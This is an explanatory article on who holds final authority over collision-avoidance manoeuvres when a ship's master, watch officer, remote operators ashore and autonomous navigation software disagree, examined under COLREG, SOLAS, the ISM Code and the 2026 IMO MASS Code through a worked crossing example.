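# Who has the final say when a ship's crew, its shore operators and its automation disagree about avoiding a collision

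## Who takes part in a collision-avoidance decision?

Avoiding a collision at sea means noticing that two ships are heading for the same place at the same time, and changing the course or speed of at least one of them before they get there. On most merchant ships, the people on the bridge do this under COLREG, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. Some cargo ships now divide the work among people on board, operators in a centre ashore and software. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS). IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for cargo ships in effect since 1 July 2026, defines a MASS as a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction.

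When several parties monitor the same encounter and more than one of them can control the rudder, they can disagree about which manoeuvre to make. Final authority is the power to decide which one the ship carries out.

### The people, the software and the Company

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 94/58/EC* (1994) defines the master as "the person having command of a ship". Because the master can't always be on the bridge, an officer of the watch navigates on the master's behalf. The officer's duties are set by STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, whose text the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reprint. The officer is the master's representative and has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for complying with COLREG. If the movements of other ships cause concern, the officer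 must notify the master immediately, but must not hesitate to act first where the ship's safety requires it. Even after the master arrives on the bridge, the officer stays responsible until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand this.

A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions, and a remote operator is a qualified person who does so. An autonomous navigation system can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions.

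*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used type of collision-avoidance planner. The planner generates a set of candidate tracks, each with a fixed change to the autopilot's course and speed, and predicts where the other ships will go. It penalises each candidate for collision risk, for breaching COLREG, for straying from the planned course and speed, and for departing from the previous choice. It then picks the track with the lowest total penalty, and repeats the calculation every five seconds. In the study, a human supervisor either approves the proposed track or takes over. A supervisor who rejects a proposal to slow down may therefore be disagreeing with how the planner weights the penalties. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots, so late decisions were far less risky than they would be on a loaded cargo ship.

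The Company is the owner, manager or other body responsible for the ship's safety management system, the written procedures by which the ship operates. It does not control the ship directly, but it influences the decision in advance. The UK guidance note *MGN 369 (M+F) Amendment 1* treats compliance with COLREG as ultimately the watch officer's responsibility, and encourages Companies to give adequate guidance on it. For a MASS, IMO recommends that the Company also document how it divides tasks between itself, the ship and any ROC.

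### Command, control, responsibility and liability

Everyday speech runs these four together, and a good deal of confusion about autonomous ships comes from that.

Command is the master's legal authority over the ship, while control is the practical ability, at a given station, to make the ship act. A master who is asleep still has command but, for the moment, no control. A remote operator with a working console and data link may have control without command, and software that is steering also has control in this sense. The definition of control that IMO adopted, "purposeful action on or in a process, to meet specified objectives", applies equally to a person and a computer. The MASS Code has no corresponding definition of command. To override is to take over functions that are under autonomous or remote operation, which transfers control but not command.

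Responsibility is the duty to see that a task is in order. Two people can hold it at once, as when the master is responsible for the ship and the officer for its navigation during the watch. Liability is the legal consequence after something has gone wrong, and it can extend to a shipowner who took no part in the decision. Under Rule 2(a) of COLREG, nothing in the rules exonerates a vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary precautions of seamen. That list dates from 1972 and does not mention remote operators.

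### How navigators detect and measure the risk

The oldest test for collision risk needs only a compass. If the direction to another ship stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide.

In this example, a MASS ("our ship") is heading north at 12 knots in open water and clear weather. Another cargo ship is approaching from starboard (the right), heading west at 16 knots. It is 6 nautical miles away on a bearing of 053 degrees, which is 53 degrees to the right of our ship's bow. The courses cross at a right angle, so the closing speed is √(12² + 16²) = 20 knots, and the ships would close the 6 miles in 18 minutes. After nine minutes, our ship has gone 1.8 miles north and the other 2.4 miles west. The range is now 3 miles and the bearing is still 053 degrees, so from the bridge the other ship looks larger but has not shifted.

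Radar plotting puts numbers on this. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the time to CPA is how long they will take to reach it. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to ours and **v** its velocity relative to ours, then

time to CPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the CPA is the length of **r** + **v** × (time to CPA). Here **r** is 4.8 miles east and 3.6 miles north, and **v** is 16 knots westward and 12 knots southward. The formulas give a time of 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, and a CPA of zero.

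*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of sensing and avoidance methods, lists the range at the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to CPA as the conventional indicators of collision risk. Human training also relies on them. In the simulator that *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026) describes, students report both values, then name the rule that applies and recommend an action.

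The numbers are only as accurate as the measurements used to calculate them. If the other ship is actually making 14 knots, it will pass astern of our ship with a CPA of about 0.4 miles. But its bearing will change by only three degrees in the first nine minutes, which a hurried observer could mistake for a steady bearing.

The bridge and the ROC may also be using different data. Many ships broadcast their identity, position and movement by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* (2022) advises officers to base avoiding action primarily on what they see and on radar. AIS gives a ship's movement over the ground, whereas COLREG decisions need its movement through the water. Many fishing vessels do not carry AIS, so a console that relied on it could leave out a fishing boat that a lookout could see clearly.

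### The rules that govern a crossing

The US Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* prints the international text in full. Six of its rules contain most of the requirements for two crossing ships, and Rule 2 applies to all of them.

Rule 5 in *COLREG* (2026), the current printed edition, requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". It makes no exception for a ship with nobody on board, where cameras and microphones have to supply the sight and hearing.

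Under Rule 7, a ship must use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists. It must treat the risk as real if there is any doubt or if the compass bearing of the approaching ship does not appreciably change, and it must not make assumptions based on scanty information. Rule 8 requires avoiding action to be positive, in ample time and consistent with good seamanship. A change of course or speed must be large enough for the other ship to notice it readily, by eye or on radar, and ships should avoid a series of small changes. With enough sea room, a change of course alone may be the most effective action, provided that it does not lead to another close encounter. If necessary, a ship must slow down or stop to avoid the collision or gain time to think. The ships must pass at a safe distance, and the navigator must keep checking until the other ship is past and clear.

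Rules 15 to 17 assign roles to ships in sight of one another. Under Rule 15, when two power-driven vessels cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. Navigators call it the give-way vessel. Our ship is the give-way vessel in the example, so under Rule 16 it must take early and substantial action to keep well clear.

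The other ship is the stand-on vessel, and its duties under Rule 17 change as the range closes. At first it must keep its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will go. It may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, but if circumstances allow, it should not then turn to port for a ship on its own port side. It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone. The give-way vessel remains obliged to keep out of the way throughout.

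Rule 2(b) qualifies all the other rules. It requires anyone applying them to take account of all dangers and special circumstances, including the limitations of the ships, that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

### Why competent navigators disagree

None of these rules gives a distance or a number of minutes. Zarzycki, Gil and colleagues, in *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, note that the strict meaning of "ample time" is ambiguous, which leaves human officers room for judgement but is an obstacle for programmers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) likewise notes that "safe distance" has no standard quantitative definition. One method in that review turns the vague terms into scores between 0 and 1 and produces advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly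 adjust". This makes the software consistent, but it also means that somebody chose the scale months earlier and far from the encounter.

Knowing the rules does not ensure that officers follow them. The Nautical Institute's *Why do ships 'zig' when they should have 'zagged'?* reports on a group of officers who answered questions after handling an encounter. All scored 100% on the duties of stand-on and give-way vessels, yet some had just turned to port, contrary to Rule 17, and all of them thought their first action had been appropriate. The article attributes this to satisficing, meaning that they looked for a manoeuvre that would let them pass at a "safe" distance, whatever the rules required.

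Courts also disagree about which ship should give way. In February 2015 the container ship *Ever Smart*, leaving the port of Jebel Ali, collided with the tanker *Alexandra 1*, which was waiting near the channel entrance for a pilot. The ships had been in sight of each other and closing on a steady bearing for about 23 minutes. The High Court held that the crossing rules did not apply, partly because *Alexandra 1* was not on a steady course, and made *Ever Smart* 80% liable. The Court of Appeal agreed. Both courts had nautical assessors to advise them. In 2021, six years after the collision, five UK Supreme Court judges unanimously held in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* that a steady bearing on a crossing course was enough for the crossing rules to apply and that *Alexandra 1* should have given way, so the High Court had to divide the liability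 again.

That was a hard case, at the mouth of a channel with one ship barely under way. The example is a simple crossing in open water, with both ships on steady courses. Our ship must give way, but people can still disagree about how it should do so.

### One crossing, three proposals

Now add a fishing boat with its nets out, lying to starboard in the water that our ship would need for a turn.

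The officer of the watch wants to turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship. This is the textbook response under Rules 15 and 16, and a large turn is easy for the other ship to see. If our ship could turn 40 degrees at once, the closest point of approach (CPA) would increase from zero to about 1.6 miles. The fishing boat is the objection, because under Rule 18 a power-driven vessel must keep out of the way of a vessel engaged in fishing. Under Rule 8, our ship should also not escape one close encounter by creating another.

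The autonomous navigation system proposes slowing down, because it assigns a heavy collision penalty to every track to starboard, where the fishing boat is. Rule 8 also allows this. An immediate drop to 6 knots would let the other ship cross about 1.7 miles ahead, much the same margin as the officer's turn would give. But a drop to 10 knots would leave only half a mile, and a heavy ship slows gradually, so the other ship's crew may not notice the change for some time.

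The remote operator wants to hold course and speed because someone on the other ship has said by radio that it will pass astern. If that is true, our ship doesn't need to do anything and the fishing boat is in no danger. This proposal has the least support in the rules. To pass astern, the other ship would have to either slow down, when Rule 17 requires it to keep its speed, or turn to port towards a ship on its own port side, which Rule 17 warns against. There is also no immediate danger yet that could justify departing from the rules under Rule 2.

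Passing agreements made by radio have a poor record. *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2* recounts a case, published in 2006, in which a ship arranged its passing with someone on a different vessel from the one approaching. In a 2014 collision, in open sea with hardly any traffic, the officers on both ships had relied solely on the radio to negotiate a manoeuvre contrary to COLREG. The note does not ban the practice and accepts that mariners may sometimes resort to it, for example in pilotage waters. The remote operator may also have correctly identified the other ship and heard a clear promise from it.

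The ship cannot safely act on two of these ideas at once. If the officer turns our ship 53 degrees to starboard while the other ship turns 37 degrees to port as agreed, the two will be head-on and closing at 28 knots instead of 20.

The dispute comes in two versions. In both, the software is steering when it begins, and the proposals are the same.

In the crewed version, the officer of the watch is on the bridge and can see both the other ship and the fishing boat. The master is in the cabin and can come up to the bridge. The remote operator sits in the ROC and can steer the ship from a console.

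In the uncrewed version, nobody is on board and the master is at the ROC. The officer of the watch is there too, working from a console, and is therefore also a remote operator. The colleague who took the radio call sits at another console. They can talk across the room, unlike the bridge and the ROC in the crewed version. But they all see the fishing boat through the ship's sensors, and every order they give travels over a data link. If the link fails, the master remains in command, but only the software can move the rudder.

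## Can anyone ashore overrule the master of an ordinary crewed ship?

Existing law forbids anyone, including the ship's owner, to stop the master from making or carrying out a decision that the master judges necessary for safety. Governments agreed the first treaty version of this rule in 1995, when people ashore could call a merchant ship but could not steer it. The owner can still tell the master which cargo to load and where to take it.

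### The treaty rule

The rule is regulation 34-1 in chapter V of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which the UK Government's draft guidance note *Annex B* (2026) quotes in full. Under it, the owner, the charterer (a business that hires the ship), the Company and "any other person" may not "prevent or restrict" the master from "taking or executing" a decision that, in the master's "professional judgement", is needed to keep people safe at sea and protect the marine environment. The regulation applies to every type and size of vessel, according to the UK Government's *MGN 610 (M+F) Amendment 1* (2025). It does not specify where the master has to be, which becomes important once a master can work ashore.

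On a ship with a second set of controls, the most important word is "executing". Suppose that, in the crewed version of the example, the master comes up to the bridge and orders the turn to starboard. A remote operator who then steered the ship back to its old course would be restricting the execution of the master's decision, and "any other person" is broad enough to include that operator. Software is not a person, but a Company that installed a system the master could not override might still be in breach, though the wording does not settle this.

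People ashore are still free to advise the master; a manager may call the bridge, pass on information and argue for slowing down. A standing order requiring the master to get the office's approval before any large change of course would be harder to defend, because waiting for an answer in a close encounter could restrict the master as much as a refusal.

### The ISM Code

The second text is the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which governs how Companies run their ships and is reprinted in the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 336/2006* (2006). Under section 5.2, the Company should establish in its safety management system that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" about safety and pollution prevention, and to request the Company's help. This is broader than the SOLAS rule because it isn't limited to necessary decisions. It is also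 less direct, because the Company has to write the master's authority into its own procedures. The manual for research ships at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) in the United States describes the master's authority at sea as "supreme and overriding".

The Code requires every Company to appoint a designated person ashore who has direct access to top management. That person monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure that it gets enough resources and support, but the role does not include directing the ship.

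The ISM Code is binding even though it uses the word "should", because SOLAS makes compliance mandatory for most large merchant ships. The draft of the UK Government's *Merchant Shipping (International Safety Management (ISM) Code) Regulations 2026* explicitly treats each "should" as an obligation. A Company that seriously breaches the ISM Code can lose the certificate it needs to operate ships. The MASS Code also uses "should", but no treaty makes it mandatory.

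### The penalty for interfering

In the UK, interference is also a crime. The *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2020* apply regulation 34-1 to British ships anywhere and to most foreign ships in UK waters. A breach is an offence by "the person responsible". Conviction on indictment, the procedure for more serious cases, carries a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

The 2020 regulations don't specify further who is responsible. Regulations proposed for 2027 would name the owner, the charterer, the Company or any other person responsible, and would keep the same penalty, according to the UK Government's *Annex D Offences and Penalties Comparison Table between 2020 and 2026 Regs*. UK law also follows chapter V as it changes, so if IMO amended regulation 34-1 to deal with remote operators, the new wording would apply in the UK as soon as it came into force internationally.

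### Which decisions the rule protects

The UK Government's *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*, which implemented the 1995 version of the rule, protected decisions necessary for "the safe navigation of the ship". The current text refers to life and the marine environment instead. The change hardly matters for a collision between two crewed ships, since people could die and fuel could spill. It might matter if an uncrewed ship were about to hit an empty barge and the master wanted only to save the hull. Read literally, the "and" in the current text would require a decision to serve both aims. That can hardly be the intention, because an owner could then veto a rescue that had no bearing on pollution.

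SOLAS does not define "professional judgement", but the phrase makes the master's own assessment the test. An owner who thinks half a mile is enough room therefore can't cancel a turn that would give 1.6 miles. But the judgement has to be one that a trained mariner could form from the facts, and it has to concern safety. It does not cover choosing a longer route for comfort.

In *The Hill Harmony* (2000), a charterer had ordered a ship to cross the North Pacific by the shortest route, but the ship took a longer one further south after meeting heavy weather on an earlier voyage. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the charterer was entitled to choose the route and that the owner had not shown a good safety reason for refusing. The judges also accepted that a master may refuse an order that would expose the ship to unacceptable danger. The case was about who paid for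 the lost time under a contract, so it doesn't interpret regulation 34-1, but it suggests that citing the master's judgement is not enough to make a commercial choice a safety decision.

The three proposals in the example, to turn, to slow down and to hold on, are all attempts to avoid a collision rather than commercial decisions, so nobody ashore may block the master's choice among them. Under Rule 2(a) of COLREG, however, the master may still have to answer for a bad manoeuvre.

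### When the master is not on the bridge

Regulation 34-1 mentions only the master. In the example, the master is in the cabin at first, and the officer of the watch wants to turn. If the remote operator forbids the turn at that point, has anyone broken the rule?

There is a good argument that stopping an officer from following the master's standing orders interferes with the master's own decision, because the officer represents the master and carries out those orders while the master is below. The argument is weaker if the officer is improvising, because the regulation protects what the master judges necessary and the master has not yet made a judgment. Even then, an instruction from the ROC does not cancel the officer's own duty to act for the ship's safety. However, the officer is not protected by an explicit ban on interference backed by a prison sentence. A Company can fill much of this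 gap, since the ISM Code already requires it to document the authority of everyone whose work affects safety.

If there is time, the officer can solve the legal problem by calling the master. Once the master adopts the officer's plan, it is the master's decision and has full legal protection.

The master may also disagree with the officer, and can then either give an order, such as to slow down, and leave the officer in charge of the watch, or take over the navigation. A takeover takes effect only once the master has said so and the officer has understood. This takes a few seconds if the master says "I have the watch" and the officer repeats it back. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping (Training, Certification and Safe Manning) Regulations, 2021*, which acts.co.za publishes and which follow STCW, forbid the officer to leave the bridge before the takeover takes effect.

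Under STCW, an ordinary change of watch between two officers must wait until any avoiding manoeuvre is finished, but the master can take over halfway through a turn.

### Commercial pressure

A master can have the final say in law and still be reluctant to use it. IMO recognised this in *Resolution A.443(XI)* (1979), which noted numerous reports of breaches of the conventions and warned that economic and other pressures should not interfere with a master's safety decisions. The resolution invited governments to ensure that no owner or charterer constrained such decisions, and to protect masters from unjustifiable dismissal for using their judgement properly, with a right of appeal. SOLAS later made the first request binding in similar words, but its Regulation 34-1 includes no protection against dismissal. A master who fears losing the next contract therefore has to look to employment law,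 which varies from country to country.

Some masters may still hesitate to use their overriding authority for fear of repercussions, according to a guide for crews from the International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of the mutual insurers that cover most of the world's merchant fleet for liabilities to third parties. The guide, *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, advises masters never to give in to external pressure on safety. It also advises managers to assure masters in advance that they will have the Company's support, and to back them after any legitimate use of the authority.

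The clubs handle the claims when ships collide, so they are well placed to notice such reluctance, but they also have a financial interest in masters acting early. Neither the guide nor the 1979 resolution gives figures, and the guide describes no cases. Together the two documents are reasonable evidence that commercial pressure exists, but not of how often it changes what a master does.

It probably weighs more on a decision to delay sailing for a storm, which can set the ship back days, than on a turn that adds a few minutes. A ROC could change this, because an operator who works for the Company and watches the encounter live can object during it. On an ordinary ship, the office learns about most avoiding manoeuvres afterwards, if at all.

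### What a pilot shows about a remote operator

Masters have long let pilots direct their ships. A pilot is a local expert who boards near a port or in difficult waters, and British legislation defines one as a person "not belonging to a ship who has the conduct thereof". In practice the pilot decides the course and speed and gives the helmsman orders, while the master keeps command. Many ports require ships to take a pilot.

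Under STCW, the pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties for the ship's safety. They must cooperate closely with the pilot and keep checking the ship's position and movement. An officer who doubts what the pilot is doing must ask the pilot and, if the doubt remains, notify the master immediately and take whatever action is necessary before the master arrives. The master may intervene and, if necessary, take over from the pilot. The Panama Canal is an exception because its rules give the pilot control of the ship's navigation.

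The UK's 1997 regulations protected the master's discretion but also expressly preserved the powers of pilots and harbour masters. They evidently treated protecting the master as compatible with letting someone else direct the ship.

Pilotage therefore supports part of the case for remote operation, because a master can hand over the conduct of the ship, even to someone outside the crew, and remain in command. Under the STCW procedure, an officer who doubts a pilot's actions asks the pilot, calls the master and acts in the meantime. The same procedure would suit doubts about a remote operator quite well.

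A remote operator controls the ship more directly than a pilot usually does. A pilot stands on the bridge, sees what the master sees and usually works through a helmsman. If the pilot orders starboard rudder and the master says "midships", the helmsman hears both and should obey the master. A remote operator's command goes from the console to the steering gear, with no helmsman to hear an objection. Unless the system gives the bridge priority, the rudder may already be moving when the officer notices. Pilots are also more independent, since they normally answer to a port or pilotage authority, whereas a remote operator may work for the same Company that wants the ship to arrive on time.

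### What a traffic service shows

A vessel traffic service (VTS) looks more like a ROC because its operators sit ashore, follow ships by radar and AIS, and talk to them by radio. The UK Government describes a VTS as a designated service that can interact with traffic and respond to developing situations in its area. Local regulations make participation mandatory in most ports and territorial seas.

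VTS operators can tell a ship that a tanker is leaving its berth, advise it to wait, or instruct it not to enter a channel. An instruction can have legal force, but under IMO's current guidelines, Resolution A.1158(32), a ship may depart from it when safety or protection of the environment requires. The previous guidelines, from 1997, recommended that instructions specify only the result, such as staying out of the channel, and leave course and engine orders to the master or pilot.

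So the law already accepts that someone ashore may see a danger sooner than the bridge does and may have authority to direct a ship's movements. A remote operator does not necessarily have the same authority as a VTS, which gets its powers from a public authority and manages traffic for everyone in the area. The remote operator acts for one ship, and an instruction from the Company's ROC carries only the authority the Company can give, which regulation 34-1 limits.

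If a master rejects a VTS instruction, the ship keeps doing what the bridge has ordered, because the VTS operator can't move the rudder from ashore. But if a master and a remote operator send conflicting commands, the ship follows whichever one its control system accepts. Although Regulation 34-1 makes it unlawful for the remote operator to override the master's safety decision, the ship may still carry out the operator's command.

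## Whom does the 2026 MASS Code put in charge?

Under the MASS Code, one human master should be in charge of each ship at all times, even while software is steering. The master may work ashore, but should be on board whenever anyone else is. The Code sets no order of rank below the master, so if an officer on the bridge and a remote operator disagree before anyone has reached the master, the ship's own documents have to specify whose decision stands.

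### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and to any ROC that operates them. It does not apply to high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to vessels under 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume).

Extra automation makes a ship a MASS only if it supports or replaces the crew in some function, either by performing the function autonomously or by letting someone perform it from elsewhere. One such function is enough, so a ship with a full crew can come under the Code for collision avoidance alone. The Code then applies if the flag state, which registers and certifies the ship, considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. Both versions of our ship could qualify.

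The Code is not mandatory, so it cannot override the binding rules on the master's authority. When IMO (2026) announced the Code's adoption, it stressed that a MASS must still comply with SOLAS and the other mandatory conventions. The legal scholar da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, expects the Code's legal significance to depend largely on how flag states use it to approve and certify ships. A flag state could make one of the Code's recommendations a condition of approval, and the Company would then have to follow it.

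### One master at a time

The main provisions on command are in Part II. Under paragraph 8.7.3, a human master should be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene when necessary. The word "human" matters because the Code uses "agent" for whoever performs or supervises a control action, and an agent can be a person or software. Software can steer the ship or supervise other software, but it should not be the master.

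Paragraph 14.2.1.10 makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times", with no exception for a master who is asleep or whose data link has failed. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre (ROC). But if there are "crew or persons on board", the master should be on board too, to ensure the safety of personnel and operations.

Several masters may serve in turn on one voyage, provided that only one is responsible at any moment. A ship could leave port under a master on board, put its crew ashore by boat and cross the sea under a master at a ROC. When command passes to a ROC, between ROCs or within one, IMO recommends that the incoming master have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation, and be fully familiar with the ship and the ROC, before taking responsibility. The recommendation does not cover a handover from a ROC to a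 master who has just boarded, though a master new to the bridge needs the same preparation.

Suppose the master's shift at the ROC ends nine minutes before the two ships in the example would collide, and the new master has not yet noticed the fishing boat or heard about the radio call. The outgoing master should keep command and the final say on the manoeuvre until the new master understands the whole situation.

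The Code refers to the master's overriding authority only once. Paragraph 11.2.3.5 lists "maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master" among the things a Company should consider in its safety management system. It appears in a passage about the safety and well-being of personnel, between responsibilities and emotional pressure. The chapter supplements the ISM Code, which already obliges the Company to write the master's authority into its procedures. The softer wording does not weaken that obligation, though it would offer little protection on its own.

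Part III recommends that an autonomous navigation system be unable to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. There is no matching recommendation that the master approve avoiding manoeuvres. The system should be able to comply with COLREG, follow its route within preset limits, and alert the master if circumstances require a departure from the plan. The master may therefore approve a route and then leave the software to make small turns along it.

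### Who has the last word in the crewed version

In the crewed version of the crossing, the officer of the watch is on board, so the master should be as well. Once the master has reached the bridge or given an order from the cabin, the master decides under both the Code and the older treaties whether the ship turns, slows down or keeps its course and speed. The remote operator cannot claim to be a second master, because there should be only one, on board the ship.

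Disagreements are hardest to resolve before anyone has reached the master. If the officer wants to turn to starboard and the remote operator wants to hold course, no provision in Parts I to III ranks one above the other. Paragraph 14.3.3 allows people on board and ashore to share a watch if there are clear lines of authority and responsibility between them, and paragraph 14.2.1.6, on safe manning, contains much the same condition. IMO thus recommends that every such ship have clear lines of authority, but leaves others to decide who ranks above whom.

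Both the officer and the remote operator have a case for the final say. The officer is the master's representative under STCW and can see the fishing boat through the window. The remote operator may be the person the ship's documents name to supervise the navigation software and step in when it goes wrong. A remote operator should be qualified to at least the STCW standard, so qualifications do not settle the matter. On a ship with its master aboard, the officer has the better claim, because the officer's duty to act for the ship's safety comes from a binding convention and the operator's role comes from the Company. However, this is an inference from other rules, and the officer and operator should not have to work it out during a close encounter.

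At least three documents could settle in advance who is in charge. The concept of operations, which describes how the ship works, should identify who supervises each function and from where. The minimum safe manning document should define which posts people fill on board and which at the ROC. The Company's safety management system should contain the watchkeeping arrangements. If a separate business runs the ROC, it may have its own management system that supplements the Company's. These documents need to be consistent, though different people may write them in different years.

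A Company could settle most of this with one sentence: "Until the master takes over, the officer of the watch on board decides on avoiding manoeuvres, and the remote operator may advise." For a ship whose bridge is unattended at night, it could instead let the remote operator decide and the officer advise. A clause requiring the bridge and the ROC to "cooperate closely" would not settle which of them decides.

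A flag state may treat a ROC as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that the STCW watchkeeping rules can also apply to remote operators. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*, one delegation objected in May 2026 that there was too little experience with ROCs to decide whether they could have that status. The Committee's working group kept the option anyway. The same remote operator's legal status could therefore differ between two identically equipped ships with different flags.

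### Who has the last word in the uncrewed version

Here the master can listen to the officer of the watch and the colleague who took the radio call, consider the software's proposal to slow down, and decide. Nobody in the room should outrank the master, even if the master works for a different company from the one that runs the ROC.

If the master has left the room, both people at the consoles are remote operators, and the Code does not rank them either. The officer can argue that the Company assigned the watch to the officer and not to the colleague, which is a good argument if the ROC's procedures record the assignment. If the two are sharing the watch, the procedures have to name who decides.

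The master may also be in the room but busy with another ship. Each MASS should have only one master at a time, but nothing in Parts I to III limits a master to one MASS. Nautilus Federation's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee*, which describes the Committee's 2025 session from the seafarers' side, reports that IMO considered proposals to let one master take charge of several ships and postponed them until after a trial period with the Code. For now, a flag state has to decide whether to allow this when it approves the arrangement.

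The boundary between the two versions is not clear-cut. Read literally, "crew or persons on board" includes a pilot, a visiting technician or someone pulled from the sea. Yet the chapter on search and rescue recommends equipment that works safely without a crew, and arrangements for rescued people to communicate with a ROC. If our ship hit the fishing boat and then picked up its crew, it would have people on board but no master on board. IMO can hardly have meant that the ship should leave them in the water, so the master-on-board rule probably concerns people whose presence the Company has planned, although the text does not include that limit.

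### How governments, unions and industry reached this rule

IMO began with a "regulatory scoping exercise" to check how far its existing conventions could apply to autonomous ships. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), in its account of the exercise, listed basic terms that still needed clarifying, including the meaning of "master" and the status of the remote operator. It also pointed out that seafarers might still be on board a ship that the exercise classed as unmanned.

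IMO then set up a joint working group of its safety, legal and facilitation committees. The group discussed the responsibilities of the master and crew at its first session, in September 2022. The Nautical Institute's *MASS*, an article written with that session in mind, called for adequate crewing as a precaution and warned against compromising safety even at the experimental stage.

By April 2023 the group had agreed on the core of today's rule, that a ship should have a human master in every mode, with the means to intervene. Whether that master had to be on board would depend on the technology and on whether people were aboard. IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2024) records the harder arguments that came a year later. One delegation read the ISM Code as implying that the master needed to be on the ship, and feared that moving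 command ashore could undermine the existing system.

The dispute was mainly about who would command a crew at sea if the link to a master ashore failed. One suggestion was that a person on board with a master's qualifications could take on the master's tasks until the link returned. Others replied that taking over requires more than the right certificate. A third view was that the master could continue from the remote operations centre (ROC), delegating tasks as necessary, as long as there were backup plans and a sufficient connection. Another concern was that frequent changes of master at an ROC, to match the watch schedule, could make the authority hard to exercise, although ferries commonly change masters this way.

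The joint group agreed that the master's overriding authority and responsibility cannot be delegated, although certain tasks can. It left the Maritime Safety Committee to decide whether the master may be ashore while crew are on board. Later in May 2024, according to IMO slides on the Committee's session, one of its working groups agreed that the master needs to be on board whenever anyone else is.

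Seafarers' organisations had pressed for this, including the union Nautilus, which had argued for it throughout. The Nautilus Federation called the 2025 outcome a firm decision. A March 2025 draft held by the Council of the EU sets out a joint plan by Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK to rewrite the chapter on the human element, in partnership with the union federation ITF, the Nautical Institute and the international federation of shipmasters' associations. In May 2026 IMO reaffirmed the master-on-board rule, as the trade site Infomarine reported in *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*.

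The rule keeps the master and crew together, so they don't depend on a communications link that could fail. But a Company that wants to save the expense of a master at sea has to take everyone else off the ship too.

At the session that adopted the Code, the Cook Islands said the Code took too little account of the human element and asked what would happen to seafarers who lost their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. Other delegations warned against creating unintended barriers while the technology was still evolving. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping, asked for a systematic review of what was holding the technology back and for strict deadlines for the steps towards a mandatory code.

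The history also helps to explain why the Code does not set out what an officer or a remote operator may decide on the master's behalf. Before adoption, the Committee considered whether to include separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties, but IMO records that it saw no need for them "at this stage". The Code therefore has no paragraph setting out the 2024 agreement that some tasks can be delegated but overriding authority cannot.

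### Responsibility without the means to use it

A clear rule on who is master does not guarantee that the master can do the job. Da Luz argues that the main risk may be a "capability gap", in which a named person is responsible but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to act, rather than a "responsibility gap", in which nobody answers for the ship. He is writing about operational responsibility, which he separates from liability and from the accountability of software developers.

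The argument builds on two paragraphs about human oversight. Under 8.7.1, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. Under 8.7.4, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. Someone who only receives a proposal and presses "accept" would meet neither requirement. Da Luz thinks the master must be able to judge whether the output is reliable in the conditions for which the software was designed, but need not be able to retrace every step of a calculation.

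In the uncrewed version, the screen may show only a proposal to slow to 10 knots. To judge it, the master needs to know that the fishing boat is the reason for not turning and that the planner has no information about the radio promise. The master also needs time. A proposal that appears when the ships are two miles apart and closing at 20 knots leaves six minutes, and the Code does not define "ample". If the colleague at the next console works for another company, the master needs recognised authority over them. Da Luz adds that investigators must later be able to reconstruct whether intervention was realistically possible, which depends on the ship's records.

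The wording of the Code supports him. The master's responsibility under 14.2.1.10 is unconditional, whereas the information and time are things the master "should" be given. Nothing in the Code suspends the responsibility if they are not provided. Paragraph 8.7.4 may not even cover every master. It refers to "onboard crew", defined as people physically on the ship, and to remote operators, who operate functions from a ROC. A master who supervises from a ROC without operating anything does not clearly fit either description. This is probably a drafting accident, and other paragraphs give the master alerts and the means to intervene, but a flag state would do well to close the gap.

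A sleeping master on an ordinary ship is in a similar position, but an officer on the bridge then has the information and the controls, whereas nobody has them if the link to an uncrewed ship fails.

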